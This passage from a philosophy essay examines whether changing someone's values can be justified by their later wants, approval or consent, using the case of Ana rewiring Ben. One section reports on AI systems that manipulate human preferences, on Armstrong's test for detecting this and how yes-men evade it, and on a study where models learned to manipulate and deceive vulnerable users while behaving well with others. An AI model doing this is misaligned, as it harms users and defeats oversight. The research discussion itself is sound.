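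If vanished wants don't count, the −20 becomes 0, and the results are these:

| Which wants count? | Leave Ben alone | Rewrite him |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60 | 80 |
| All of them, but only while he has them | 60 | 100 |
| Those that exist on either choice | 60 | −20 |
| Those that exist on either choice, but only while he has them | 60 | 0 |

Ignoring the vanished wants makes Ana's case stronger on the view that adds up every want, because the wants she destroyed no longer count against her, as long as she destroys all of them. The preference-affecting view still favours leaving Ben alone, but the reason is now that he misses out on 60 rather than that he ends up below zero.

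The 60 in the last row depends on how we count wants. It comes from satisfying Ben's old wants next week and next year, and he'll still have them next week only if Ana leaves him alone. If each day's wanting is a separate want, then none of Ben's wants after Monday night exist on both choices, each option scores 0, and the view gives no reason to object to what Ana does. To avoid this, its defenders have to treat a want that continues from Monday into Tuesday as one want, which Ana cuts short. That seems reasonable for wanting to finish a boat, but I'm less sure about wanting a cup of tea.

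### The new wants are real

By Tuesday Ben is miserable unless he is counting, so giving his new wants no weight would injure him again. Dietz imagines a woman whom a hypnotist has made want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, having it surely does. A bystander who knew the hypnosis was coming and couldn't stop it would also do her some good by ordering the book in advance.

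Preference-affecting views can allow for this if whether a want counts depends on who is choosing. Ben wants to count grass whether or not the park keeper opens the gate early, so his want counts when she decides. It didn't count for Ana on Monday night because whether he had it depended on her. By Tuesday she can no longer choose whether he has it, so it counts for her too.

Dietz worked out this proposal in detail and found odd results. Suppose a neighbour watches through the window as Ana operates on Ben, and can't intervene. What Ben will want doesn't depend on the neighbour, so she counts all his wants and gets a total of 80 with the operation against 60 without it. She should therefore think Ben is lucky. Worse, if Ben wakes up during the operation, he should agree with her, because he can't stop it either.

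The neighbour could answer that she is judging Ana's choice and should therefore take Ana's point of view. That gives the right verdict, but it makes Ben's well-being depend on whose choice we are considering, even when we know everything that happens in his life. People don't usually think well-being works that way.

Dorsey avoids this by restricting self-interested reasons instead of well-being. He accepts that satisfying new wants can raise a person's well-being, but denies that this gives the person a self-interested reason to acquire them. In one of his cases, an athlete with Olympic ambitions and mixed prospects could take a pill that would make him content with being competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks the athlete has no self-interested reason to take it, even if his well-being would be higher, and that being content with shuffleboard would be a terrible tragedy. Dietz objects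 that if it would be a tragedy for the athlete, it would surely make him worse off, so we shouldn't have assigned higher well-being to the shuffleboard life.

### Creating wants that go unsatisfied

Suppose Ana leaves Ben's old wants as they are and adds a powerful longing to walk on the Moon, which he will never do. His old wants still score 60, and the new one scores −40. A view that ignores wants that exist only if she creates them gives 60 whether or not she adds the longing, even though giving someone a hopeless longing is obviously a bad thing to do to them.

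We could revise the view to count created wants when they are frustrated and ignore them when they are satisfied. Many people accept the same asymmetry in population ethics, where they think we have no duty to create happy children but do have a duty not to create miserable ones. Both asymmetries need a justification. In Ben's case, it would have to explain why a new frustrated want is bad for him but a new satisfied one isn't good for him.

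Christoph Fehige defends a view he calls antifrustrationism, on which frustrated wants are bad for us and satisfied ones are never good in themselves. A want is like a debt, in that failing to repay it is bad, but nobody gets richer by borrowing money and paying it back. In his example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red, but we don't seem to have done her a favour.

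To apply this to Ben, we need to know what was behind the totals. Suppose his 60 consisted of wants worth 80 that he would satisfy and wants worth 20 that he wouldn't. After the rewriting, his old wants are worth 40 satisfied and 60 frustrated, which makes −20. His new wants are all satisfied. Fehige's view counts only the frustration:

- If Ana leaves Ben alone, he scores −20.
- If she rewrites him and his vanished wants still count, he scores −60, so she should leave him alone.
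- If she rewrites him and his vanished wants don't count, he scores 0, so she should go ahead.

Antifrustrationism protects Ben only if failing to get things he no longer wants can be bad for him. Otherwise, Ana can also argue that she helped him by removing wants that could have been frustrated. The view also implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person who lives it than never having been born, and that a single frustrated want makes a life worse than that. Fehige accepts this, but I doubt many people will.

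### Some new wants seem to be good for people

If you introduce a friend to chess and she comes to love it, you seem to have done her some good. A teenager with no plans, or a heartbroken person who currently wants little, still has a future worth having, and much of what will make it good is something they don't want yet. Yu adds the case of a man who badly wants to be taller but can't be. It seems he'd be better off if he could come to want to be the height he is.

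A supporter of preference-affecting views can explain some of these cases. Your friend was probably already disposed to enjoy chess, so you discovered her taste for it rather than creating it. The short man presumably also wants to stop feeling bad about his height, and losing the desire to be taller would satisfy that want. But parents shape what their children are disposed to love as well as discovering it, and we don't usually think of this as neutral for the children.

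A compromise is to count created wants, but give them less weight. If their weight is *w*, rewriting Ben scores −20 + 100*w*, which exceeds 60 only if *w* is above 0.8. If vanished wants don't count, *w* only has to be above 0.6. But as with Pettigrew's average, a strong enough new want can make up for a low weight. St. Jules rejects the compromise for roughly this reason, and thinks we should listen to people's own attitudes instead of replacing them whenever the gain is large enough.

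*The Desire Machine* describes a machine that alters your brain so that you want everything that actually happens. Afterwards nothing disappoints you, you have no motive to change anything, and you sink into lethargy. If we judge the machine by the wants you have afterwards, it's the best thing that could happen to you. If we judge by the wants you had beforehand, you should refuse, but then almost every change in your wants looks like a mistake, including the ones that took you from the desires of a five-year-old to those you have now.

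The paper's solution is that desires can be fitting or unfitting, just as fear of a tiger is more fitting than fear of a duckling, and that satisfying a more fitting desire benefits you more. The machine would make you want all the injustice in the world, but that desire is unfitting, so satisfying it would do you little good. Which desires are fitting can differ between individuals. For example, wanting dog food is fitting for a dog but not for its owner.

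This would explain why learning chess is a better change than learning to count grass. It also gives up the idea that a person's own wants are the only measure of how well their life is going, as acknowledged in the paper. But it doesn't fully settle Arneson's case, because wanting to understand the world is about as fitting as a desire can be, and he still seems to lose something if he takes the pill and forgets about Sam. I think we need both a view about which wants are worth having and some special concern for the ones a person already has, though I don't know how to weigh them against each other.

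### What this rewards

Ana could fully accept a summative theory and still be too squeamish to operate on Ben, but an AI that follows a scoring rule might have no such scruples. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, has considered a system that is tasked with satisfying human preferences and can also change people with drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. It will do best by giving people whichever wants it can most easily satisfy, as Yudkowsky's imaginary AI did with its iron atoms. Armstrong calls people changed in this way "engineered fanatics".

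He suggested a way to detect such a system. Suppose it could score 90 by serving people who want to count grass and 50 by serving people who want to collect stamps. It will turn people into grass-counters. Now suppose the designers double every score for stamps, so that serving stamp collectors scores 100. If the AI couldn't influence what people want, this would make no difference, because it would still serve each person's own hobby. But if it can change people, it will start turning them into stamp collectors instead. So if people's final values depend on arbitrary details of the scoring, the AI has probably given people those values.

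Armstrong then noticed that the test fails if the AI produces yes-men, people who agree to whatever it proposes. A yes-man is in effect a version of the desire machine that is useful under almost any scoring rule. The designers can double the score for stamps or halve it, and the AI will still produce the same yes-man, so the warning sign never appears.

A preference-affecting rule would remove the reward for this, because the AI would get no credit for satisfying wants it had created. But applying the rule requires knowing what people would have wanted without the AI's influence, and Armstrong says it isn't clear how to define this. If an assistant has been recommending music to you for ten years, there may be no good answer to what you would like to listen to without that influence.

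In a 2024 study of changing reward functions, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences an AI can influence. They found that each definition either leaves room for influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious, so that it would never suggest, for example, that someone try chess.

A later experiment by Carroll, Marcus Williams and others, presented in 2025, shows a related incentive in language models. Models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive, although the experiment was about getting good ratings, not changing anyone's deeper values. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved well with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect.

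## Can approval produced by the change justify the change?

On Wednesday Ben tells Ana that he is grateful. He knows exactly what she did to him, has thought it over, and would hate to go back. But Ana chose the values he is relying on when he thanks her, which may be a reason to doubt that his approval justifies the change. Still, it may seem odd for anyone else to object on Ben's behalf if he doesn't object. Parents, teachers and doctors often hope for thanks of this kind, so it would be surprising if later approval never counted.

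### Rawls's two believers

Rawls discussed a similar case in *A Theory of Justice*. Two people hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and both can think and choose perfectly well. A psychological process would convert each of them to the other's belief against their wishes. Rawls holds that we may not put them through it, even though both would in time accept their new beliefs conscientiously.

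Rawls raises this case while discussing paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. He asks what principles people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. He thinks they would accept some paternalism, because any of them might turn out to be a small child or seriously ill and need protection from their own irrationality. But they would also want to protect their deepest aims and convictions, whatever those turned out to be. The two believers aren't being irrational, so the reason for allowing paternalism doesn't apply to them. If the prospect of later consent were enough to justify interference, a rule meant to protect people would permit attacks on anyone's convictions, provided the victims ended up grateful.

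Suppose a process turns a Catholic into a Quaker and a Quaker into a Catholic, and both later accept the change. If their acceptance justified the process, it would justify both conversions. It would also justify converting them back next year, since they would accept that too. Their acceptance doesn't depend on the merits of either religion, so whoever runs the process can get approval for any result they choose.

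### A wager on what the child will welcome

Later approval seems a better justification in ordinary family life. A four-year-old won't agree to have her teeth brushed, but her parents brush them anyway and expect her to see the point eventually. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's description of parental paternalism as a wager that children will come to recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what children will come to welcome rather than what they welcome now.

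Dworkin meant this as a limit on parents, who may impose only restrictions they can reasonably expect the child to come to agree with. Parents can also lose the wager, as when their daughter still thinks at forty that it was stupid to forbid her to climb trees. Ana runs no such risk, because she has fixed the result in advance.

Calling later approval "consent" is problematic because people normally consent before something happens. Rosemary Carter argued in "Justifying Paternalism" (1977) that consent can justify a paternalistic act even if the person gives it only afterwards. Eric Chwang's 2009 paper "A Defense of Subsequent Consent" defends the idea as coherent, while Douglas Husak has doubted that consent can be retrospective at all.

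There is reason to doubt that approval given after a change can justify it. Suppose a neighbour takes Ben's bicycle at noon without asking, and that evening Ben says he doesn't mind. He may be forgiving her or letting her know that she needn't ask next time, but neither means that she had his permission at noon.

A defender of subsequent consent can reply that later events often affect how we should describe earlier ones. A conversation on a train may turn out to have been the start of a marriage, and perhaps an act can similarly turn out to have been permissible. But people can change their minds more than once. If Ben approves on Wednesday and is furious a month later, did Monday's surgery become permissible and then stop being permissible? We could count only approval that lasts, but Ana would then have a reason to make sure Ben could never change his mind.

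Howard avoids the dispute by talking about endorsement instead of consent. She also distinguishes endorsing a decision from accepting its results. In her example, a parent gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think the gamble was indefensible. Similarly, Ben could enjoy counting grass and still think that Ana had no business operating on him. Ana's argument requires him to approve of the operation as well as enjoy its results, but she can also make him approve of it.

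### The clown's legs

In its simplest form, the principle Howard examines is that if I can predict you will be glad I did something, then doing it is a morally permissible way to treat you. By "glad" she means that you would prefer things to have gone as they did, whatever your mood. The principle covers only how we may treat that person. A surprise party might be a good way to treat John and still be unfair to his husband, who has been planning a birthday dinner. Likewise, Ben's friends might have a complaint even if Ben had none.

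This version is too permissive, because people can be glad out of ignorance or confusion. Howard therefore also requires the later gladness to be reasonable and based on adequate knowledge of one's situation.

The amended principle has several advantages. When people disagree about whether home schooling or an ordinary school would be better for a child, parents can ask what their child is likely to think of the choice later. If they can't imagine the child's future experience, they can listen to people who have lived that sort of life. The principle also lets parents choose an option other than the best one. Howard describes a deaf single mother who believes that a cochlear implant would probably benefit her deaf son most. Medical experts recommend that families speak at home to a child with an implant, but she has cultural and economic reasons to use only sign language there. It seems reasonable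 for her to decide against the implant.

Howard's counterexample comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling, who told it as a true story. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns appeared on television in Paris and explained why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that some people would now disapprove of doing this.

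Howard imagines how the father might have reasoned. The father thinks that clowning is the best profession in the world and that a proper clown needs the walk that comes from having his legs broken. He is glad that his own father broke *his* legs, so he predicts that his son will be glad too. He was right. The son, by then an old man, knew what his father had done and apparently blessed him for it, but hardly anyone will think that the father was justified.

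### "Because I administered the treatment"

Howard retells Rawls's case with a psychiatrist who is deciding whether to change a patient's philosophical beliefs by shock therapy. If we ask him why this is permissible, he says that she will be glad he did it. If we ask why she will be glad, he says, "Because I administered the treatment." The second answer gives the cause of her gladness but no reason for it. Howard agrees that approval can't justify an act when the approval depends causally on that act alone.

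But Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including our families, our bodies and the circumstances we grew up in. If having a cause discredited a value, every value would be discredited. For Howard, the weight of the approval depends on how the treatment leads to it. If the psychiatrist simply implants the approval, it does little to justify the treatment. But the patient might develop new views over time, approve of the treatment in light of them, and be able to defend them. She could then give reasons for being glad, beyond the fact that shock therapy caused her to be.

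The lack of prior permission is a serious objection to changing an adult's values, but Howard points out that it can't be an objection to everything parents do. Parents constantly influence their children's values without asking, and a child who hated her piano lessons may be fond of them later.

So it matters what Ana did to Ben. If she implanted the approval itself, so that he feels glad about the surgery and can't say why, Howard's reply doesn't help her. But she might have implanted only a love of counting grass and left Ben to reason that counting grass is wonderful, that he would never have discovered this without her, and that he is therefore glad she operated. A pianist who is grateful for her childhood lessons reasons in much the same way.

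The pianist's gratitude depends on a value that the lessons gave her, just as Ben's depends on a value that the surgery gave him. But unlike Ben, she can defend her value to people who don't share it. If her reasons are good, they support the lessons, and her approval is useful mainly because it leads us to those reasons.

Howard concludes that later approval can help justify a change but is never enough by itself. If so, we need to know what else is required.

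### Looking at the other future

In the first-person version of this reasoning, Harman treats gladness as evidence, except when it comes from attachment to how someone has turned out. Howard thinks this excludes too much, because piano lessons, camping trips and throwing away a tattered security blanket all help to shape the person who later looks back on them. She would keep the person's later attitudes as evidence but compare them with the attitudes the person would have had if things had gone the other way.

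On her view, a decision has support from later attitudes when two things are true:

1. It is reasonable to predict that the person will, reasonably, be glad about the decision.
2. It is reasonable to think that the person would, reasonably, have regretted the opposite decision.

Some of her examples show how this works. Milo, the boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wants to be out of school whenever he is in it, and in school whenever he is out. Harman discusses Stevie, a deaf baby whose parents are deciding about an implant.

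| Decision | If they do it | If they don't | What the attitudes support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a paper tonight | Glad | Regret | Working |
| Send Milo to school | Regret | Regret | Neither |
| Give Stevie an implant | Glad | Glad | Neither |
| Break the boy's legs | Glad, but doubtfully so | Glad | Leaving his legs alone |

The clown's case doesn't fit the two conditions exactly, since he would be glad either way. Howard handles it with the philosopher Jon Elster's idea of an adaptive preference. People sometimes stop wanting things because they can no longer have them, without noticing that this is why. The father can see that this might happen to his son without thinking clowning inferior, because he would be breaking the boy's legs in order to limit his options. He then can't tell whether his son will be glad because clowning is wonderful or because he has made the best of things.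 There is no such doubt if he leaves the boy's legs alone, so he should leave them alone.

Stevie's mother doesn't have to reason like this if she decides against the implant. Howard thinks she can reasonably believe that a deaf child who signs will have as many worthwhile lives open to him as a child with an implant, and that many of the obstacles he meets will come from how other people treat him. Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf, a view Howard doesn't share. Part of the method's appeal is that they don't have to settle this to use it. Stevie would probably be glad in either future, so his gladness leaves the question open, but Howard insists that this doesn't make the two options equally good. His mother has to keep weighing them on other grounds.

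Howard doesn't compare how glad the person would be in each future, because the decision affects the standards by which they judge. This gives Ben some protection, since Ana can't justify changing him by pointing out that the altered Ben would be ecstatic about grass, while the unaltered Ben would be only mildly pleased that she had left him alone.

### Ben in both futures

In the harmless version, Ben will be glad if Ana rewires him. If she doesn't, he will be content to keep building his boat, and very relieved if he ever learns what she had planned. That puts him in the same row of the table as Stevie, so his later attitudes don't support either choice.

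Even if this is a draw, it doesn't follow that Ana is free to choose. Ben already has a life, and she could have gone home on Monday night without making any decision about it. Stevie's mother is in a different position, because Stevie will have some kind of childhood whatever she does, and someone has to decide what kind. Howard concentrates on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide, but we can't set it aside for Ana, who is neither Ben's parent nor his guardian. If she was relying on Ben's gratitude to justify the surgery, and it can't, then she still owes us a justification.

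Elster's idea doesn't quite cover the grass-counter's gladness, so we can't dismiss it as adaptive too. The clown's father reduced his son's options, and the son's wants adjusted to fit. Ana left Ben's options unchanged. He could finish the boat this afternoon or telephone his friends, but he doesn't want to. We could say that an option isn't open to someone who can't bring himself to care about it. But then a vegetarian in a steakhouse would have fewer options than the other diners, and we don't usually think that this makes her contentment suspect.

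Comparing futures at least makes it harder for Ana to cheat. She can use surgery to make the rewired Ben as grateful as she likes, but she also needs the unaltered Ben to regret that she didn't operate. Surgery can't produce that regret, because the unaltered Ben never undergoes it.

Ana could try to produce it in some other way, though. Suppose that on Sunday she puts something in Ben's tea that will make ordinary life unbearable to him from Tuesday on, and that only the rewiring can stop it. If she rewires him, he will be glad, and if she doesn't, he will reasonably wish she had. Both of Howard's conditions are met on Monday night. We have to include a third future, in which Ana never touches his tea, to see what is wrong with the plan as a whole. Howard says we should consider all *relevant* possible futures, but a rewriter who draws up the list herself can easily leave that one out.

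The word "reasonably" also matters. If we call gladness about murder unreasonable, the comparison implies that Ana should leave a peaceful Ben alone, and it supports making a murderous Ben peaceful. But these sensible results again depend on our own opinion of murder. We have to take a side on the murderers, whereas Howard can discuss the clown without deciding whether his life is better or worse than other lives.

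### Approval as evidence

Ana might make a more modest claim. Perhaps Ben's approval didn't give her permission, but surely it is some sign that she chose well?

How much an agent's later approval supports the change depends on how likely the agent was to approve if the rewriter had chosen badly. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that piano lessons will be good for a certain girl. If they are good for her, there is an 80% chance that she will later approve of them, and if they aren't, there is a 30% chance that she will approve anyway. Her opinion is useful evidence either way, because approval raises the probability that the lessons were good for her to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%, and disapproval lowers it to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.35), or about 22%.

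Now suppose Ana is very skilled at securing agreement. Ben has a 99% chance of approving if the change was good and a 98% chance if it was bad. If we start at 50% again, his approval raises the probability that the change was good to only about 50.3%, but a complaint lowers it to 33%. So if the rewriter has worked hard to secure agreement, a complaint is much stronger evidence about the change than approval is.

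AI companies face this problem when they train a model to hold certain values and then ask what it thinks of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its language model, Claude, to have, and Anthropic uses the document at various stages of Claude's training. The company hopes Claude will endorse the document's core values after careful reflection, because it thinks such endorsement is good for Claude and that values others merely impose are likely to be brittle. Neither reason requires the endorsement to be evidence that the values are correct. Anthropic also says it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection. With that much influence, Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the company chose well, and disagreement is probably more informative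 because the training pushes against it.

### Acceptance that power produces

Governments have long induced people to approve of their rule. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state has to justify its power to each person it rules. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015) quotes him as saying that the fact that some people are in the power of others does nothing to legitimate their disadvantages. He also thought that whether people ask for a justification doesn't show whether the state owes them one. Anyone with a grievance can ask, and people with good reason to ask may not, because they "can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise".

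Williams therefore adopted what he called the critical theory principle, named after a tradition of social thought that studies how power shapes the beliefs that support it. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. If a king has priests teach every child that God chose him, the children's belief in this as adults adds nothing to his claim to the throne.

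It can be hard to tell what produced a belief, so Williams uses a test. According to Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Williams asks whether people would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they hadn't been subject to force. In an earlier form of the test, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he asks whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

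These two tests give different results for Ben. If Ana had never had power over his brain, he wouldn't approve of her rewriting it, so his approval doesn't count under the first test. But he already understands exactly how he came to approve, and he still approves. If Ana was thorough, no further explanation will change his mind, so his approval passes the second test. That test works for people who would object to having been manipulated, but it doesn't catch cases where the manipulator has also removed that objection. The first test is therefore safer for judging what Ana did.

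Even then, Williams's principle only implies that we should ignore Ben's approval, not that the surgery was wrong. Suppose Ben was about to murder his neighbours and Ana had no other way to stop him. Protecting the neighbours may be an excellent justification. Ana could already have given it on Monday night, when Ben was shouting at her to stop, so his later thank-you card adds nothing to it.

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle fits badly with the rest of Williams's political theory, which rests on the difference between ruling people and dominating them. In his view, the principle tests whether people would find a justification acceptable on reflection, which isn't strictly connected to whether anybody dominates them. This seems right about Ben. On Monday night he was entirely at Ana's mercy, and that would have been true even if he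 would have come to approve of the surgery on reflection. He could complain about her power over him without complaining that his thanks are unreliable, or the reverse.

### Ordinary schooling

Williams's principle may rule out too much. The law makes a six-year-old go to school, where she learns to read, argue and find things out, and where her teachers tell her that education is important. At twenty she thinks compulsory schooling is a good idea. Coercive power played a large part in producing that opinion. If we ignore her opinion for that reason, we will have to ignore nearly everybody's opinions of schools, including those of people who hated them.

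But school gives her abilities she can use to judge many things, including the school itself, whereas Ana produces Ben's verdict directly. Suppose we ask 100 former pupils, and 70 are glad they had to go, 20 don't much care and 10 hated it. All of them went through the same process, so the process alone didn't determine their answers. If all 100 gave the same answer in the same words, we would have reason to worry about what happened at the school.

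Adults who never went to school and can't read often wish that someone had taught them, and some enrol in evening classes at considerable inconvenience. School hasn't influenced them, or at least not in the same way. So the schoolgirl's approval does well by Howard's comparison, since she would probably have regretted missing school. It also does fairly well by Williams's first question, because people can value literacy without anybody having forced it on them. Ben's approval fails in both respects, because nobody whose values have been left alone wishes that someone had made him love counting grass.

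A religious upbringing is a harder case. Suppose a woman grows up in a strict religious community and is glad of it, because it taught her to know God. If her parents had left the community before she was born, she would have grown up without the faith and been glad of that. Her approval may be thoughtful and sincere, and she can give reasons for it, but it doesn't show that her parents chose well, and neither would her approval of a secular upbringing. Still, in neither case would her parents have done anything like what Ana did, since a baby has no settled convictions to overturn and parents can't avoid influencing the ones she will form.

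An education in independent thinking has this problem too, though people who favour it sometimes suppose otherwise. If a school teaches its pupils to value asking questions, they will probably approve of it later for having done so. A community that prizes obedience would be unimpressed by that approval. But the school has the advantage of giving its pupils the means to find fault with it. If they look for its faults and still approve, their approval is stronger evidence in the school's favour than it would be if they had never learned how to look.

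Rawls thought that methods of education must respect the same limits as paternalism. His swapped believers suggest testing a method by asking whether it would have worked equally well for the opposite doctrine. A teacher who lays out seven rows of eight counters can convince a child that there are 56, but she would struggle to convince him that there are 54, because he can count them. Having the class chant a slogan every morning works equally well for any slogan. Much moral education falls between these two. When a father asks his son how he would feel if someone took his lunch, he gives the boy something to think about, but the boy may also be responding to his father's disapproval.

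## Does consent given beforehand make the difference?

Ana could have avoided the argument about Ben's thanks by asking him first. Suppose that on Monday afternoon she describes the operation, answers his questions and waits for his answer, and he says yes. Most people would think much better of her than if she had crept in at night. But we still need to know whether Ben could validly consent, and what his consent allows her to do.

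### What makes a yes count

Bioethicists usually set three conditions for valid consent, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The person must be competent to make the decision, must have and understand the relevant information, and must agree voluntarily. Ben's yes doesn't permit Ana to operate if he has a raging fever, if she doesn't mention that he'll lose interest in his friends, or if she threatens to burn his boat. The standards are stricter when more is at stake. A patient can consent to a blood test by doing little more than holding out an arm, but an operation on everything a person cares about is about as serious as an intervention can be.

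People also consent to an act under a particular description. If Ben accepts Ana's offer of "an absorbing outdoor hobby", he hasn't agreed to stop caring about his sister, even if the operation that gives him the hobby also makes him stop caring about her.

Valid consent removes a protection that a person would otherwise have. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd says that it turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, points out that it can do this even when the choice is bad. A drunk first-time gambler who bets his life savings on one spin of a roulette wheel has consented to lose them, though medicine requires more for consent than casinos do. So if Ben validly agrees to spend his life counting grass, he can't complain that Ana trespassed on his mind, even if the agreement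 was foolish.

In the murder version, Ben can waive only his own protections by signing Ana's form. If the operation will lead him to kill ten people, those people have claims of their own, and they have not consented. Signing also makes Ben partly to blame for the deaths, like someone who gets drunk knowing he will drive home afterwards.

Ben's consent removes the objection that Ana acted without his permission. Even in the harmless version, it doesn't make counting grass important or show that he will be better off.

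### Can anyone be informed about values they don't hold yet?

On Monday, Ana can tell Ben that he'll count for ten hours a day, stop answering the telephone and be happy. But he can't imagine finding a lawn absorbing, and he faces Paul's question of which values to judge the new life by.

Doctors may soon face this problem regularly in psychedelic-assisted therapy, where a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin with a therapist's support. Some patients' values, beliefs and personalities change afterwards. Jacobs says informed consent has two purposes. It prevents doctors from doing anything to patients that they haven't authorised, and it helps patients choose treatments that fit their values. Jacobs thinks better consent procedures may be enough for the first purpose, but concludes that consent can't achieve the second, because the therapy may change the values a patient would use to decide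 whether it is right for her.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients often know enough to consent. A woman who has been depressed for years knows she wants to stop being depressed, and she can know that the therapy is effective. She doesn't have to imagine the drug experience to see that the treatment serves something she already values.

This is a good answer for the depression. It doesn't cover a change unrelated to her illness, such as losing her religious faith or her interest in her job. It also doesn't help Ben if he was content on Monday, because there was nothing he wanted to escape.

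Some bioethicists say we should worry less, since people validly agree to marry, move house or begin ordinary psychotherapy without being able to imagine the results. Villiger thinks these cases are different because most of the changes they bring are gradual or reversible. Someone in psychotherapy can reconsider after each session, whereas a single psychedelic session can change a person in ways that are hard to undo. *Transient or transformative?* argues that this debate exaggerates how much the drug experience drives the change. If much of the change depends on what patients do in the months afterwards, they may keep more control over it than the debate suggests.

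According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think consent without full understanding can be valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand. Others think it is enough that she knows how little she understands and wants to go ahead anyway. Ben could say, "I have no idea what it's like to love counting grass, and I'd like to find out." That seems to authorise the operation, although it doesn't show that the operation suits him.

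Ben needs much less information to refuse. He can object to the deaths without knowing how murder would feel to a murderer. Gandhi likewise knows enough about the pill to turn it down.

### Making him want it first

Suppose Ana wants to rewire Ben's brain but expects him to refuse. While he is asleep, she makes one small change to his brain so that he wants her to rewire him. She then wakes him, explains the main operation in full and asks for his permission. He thinks it over and says yes, and she operates.

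At midnight, Ben seems to meet the usual conditions for valid consent. He can reason, he knows what will happen, and nobody is threatening him. Bioethicists also worry about "undue inducement", an offer so tempting that the person can't think properly about the risks. But Ben can list every drawback of the operation, and he still wants it.

Ben's yes at midnight is like a signature Ana obtained by moving his hand, except that she changed his wants instead. Ana needs Ben's permission so that he can stop her, and he can't if she can remove his refusal without asking. If she wronged him only at eleven and the midnight operation was fine, she could get permission for anything she liked by committing one small trespass first.

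Valid consent is usually taken to require that the person is competent, informed and free from threats when they agree. It should also require that the rewriter didn't produce the consent through an earlier change the person hadn't agreed to. Williams similarly discounted acceptance that coercive power had produced.

Other people can sometimes rely on a person's want even if it has a strange cause. If a blow to the head left Ben wanting to move to the coast, and he still wanted to a year later, an estate agent could sell him a house. But suppose Ana sends Ben to another surgeon after the eleven o'clock change, and that surgeon knows what she did. The second surgeon shouldn't operate either. We already accept this about coercion, since a doctor may not take a kidney from a man who agrees only because his family has threatened him, even though the doctor threatened nobody.

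The case is different if Ben also agreed to the eleven o'clock change. Ana hadn't yet changed his values when he first gave permission, so he has little to complain about if he knew what would follow that evening.

Ana could also change Ben a little each night, as she might to get around Pettigrew's weights, and ask his permission before each operation. This looks like the ordinary psychotherapy that Villiger finds less troubling, because Ben can stop whenever he likes. If he knew at the start what values he would end up with, his original consent may cover the whole series. If he didn't, his later permissions add much less than so many permissions normally would, because Ana's earlier changes helped produce them.

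### The Russian and his wife

So far we've asked whether Ben's consent on Monday permits what happens that night. People sometimes also want their earlier decisions to govern what happens after their values have changed. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only if his wife agrees. Then he asks her to promise that she won't agree, even if he later begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

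She promises. He reaches middle age, becomes cynical, asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

Normally this would settle the matter. If you promise to drive me to the airport and I decide to take the train, I can let you off. Parfit notes exceptions for people whose judgement is clouded. If I ask you never to give me cigarettes and later plead for one, you may reasonably refuse. But the Russian isn't addicted or ill, and most people think someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him.

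Parfit suggests that the wife may, in a sense, have made her promise to someone else. He thinks that what matters in a person's survival is connections such as those of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, we may speak of an earlier self and a later self. The wife can then regard the cynic as a later self of the young man she married. Only the young man could release her, and he is no longer there to do it, just as a dead friend can't release you from a promise to look after his children.

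Parfit says only that his view of identity makes this more plausible. It doesn't follow from that view, and one can share the wife's sense of loyalty without accepting the view. She made her promise to a man who described this exact request and asked her to refuse it. The promise would have been useless to him if it lapsed as soon as he made the request.

But the middle-aged man can fairly reply that if he really is someone else, and so can't release his wife from her promise, then the young man seems to have had no right to give away his land. Parfit himself says that if I promise help from "all my later selves", it is plausible to answer that I can bind only my present self. This may be why the Russian needs a legal document and his wife's promise, since he can't trust his own promise to bind him later.

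The husband may also have learned something, perhaps by visiting the estates and finding that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. In that case he still has his old ideals but has discovered that the document doesn't serve them, so his wife should listen to him. She has less reason to listen if he has merely grown fond of hunting parties.

Much of our sympathy for the wife may be sympathy for the peasants. Suppose the young man is a greedy landowner who makes her promise never to let him give the land away, and at fifty he becomes kind and wants to give it to the people who farm it. Few of us would want her to hold him to the promise. To remove the peasants from the case, suppose he signed the land over to an opera house and now prefers a botanical garden. The promise still seems to count for something, but it would be odd for her to insist on the opera house for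 the rest of their lives.

*Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) describes both sides of this tension. Binding promises help people shape their own lives, since nobody could plan anything if every commitment lapsed with a change of mood. But a promise to collect a friend also rules out spending the afternoon reading, even if that later seems better. The Russian's wife can give weight to both points. She may refuse to revoke the document without betraying her husband, but it is less clear that she must refuse, especially if refusing would leave him with nothing to live on.

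### Ulysses contracts

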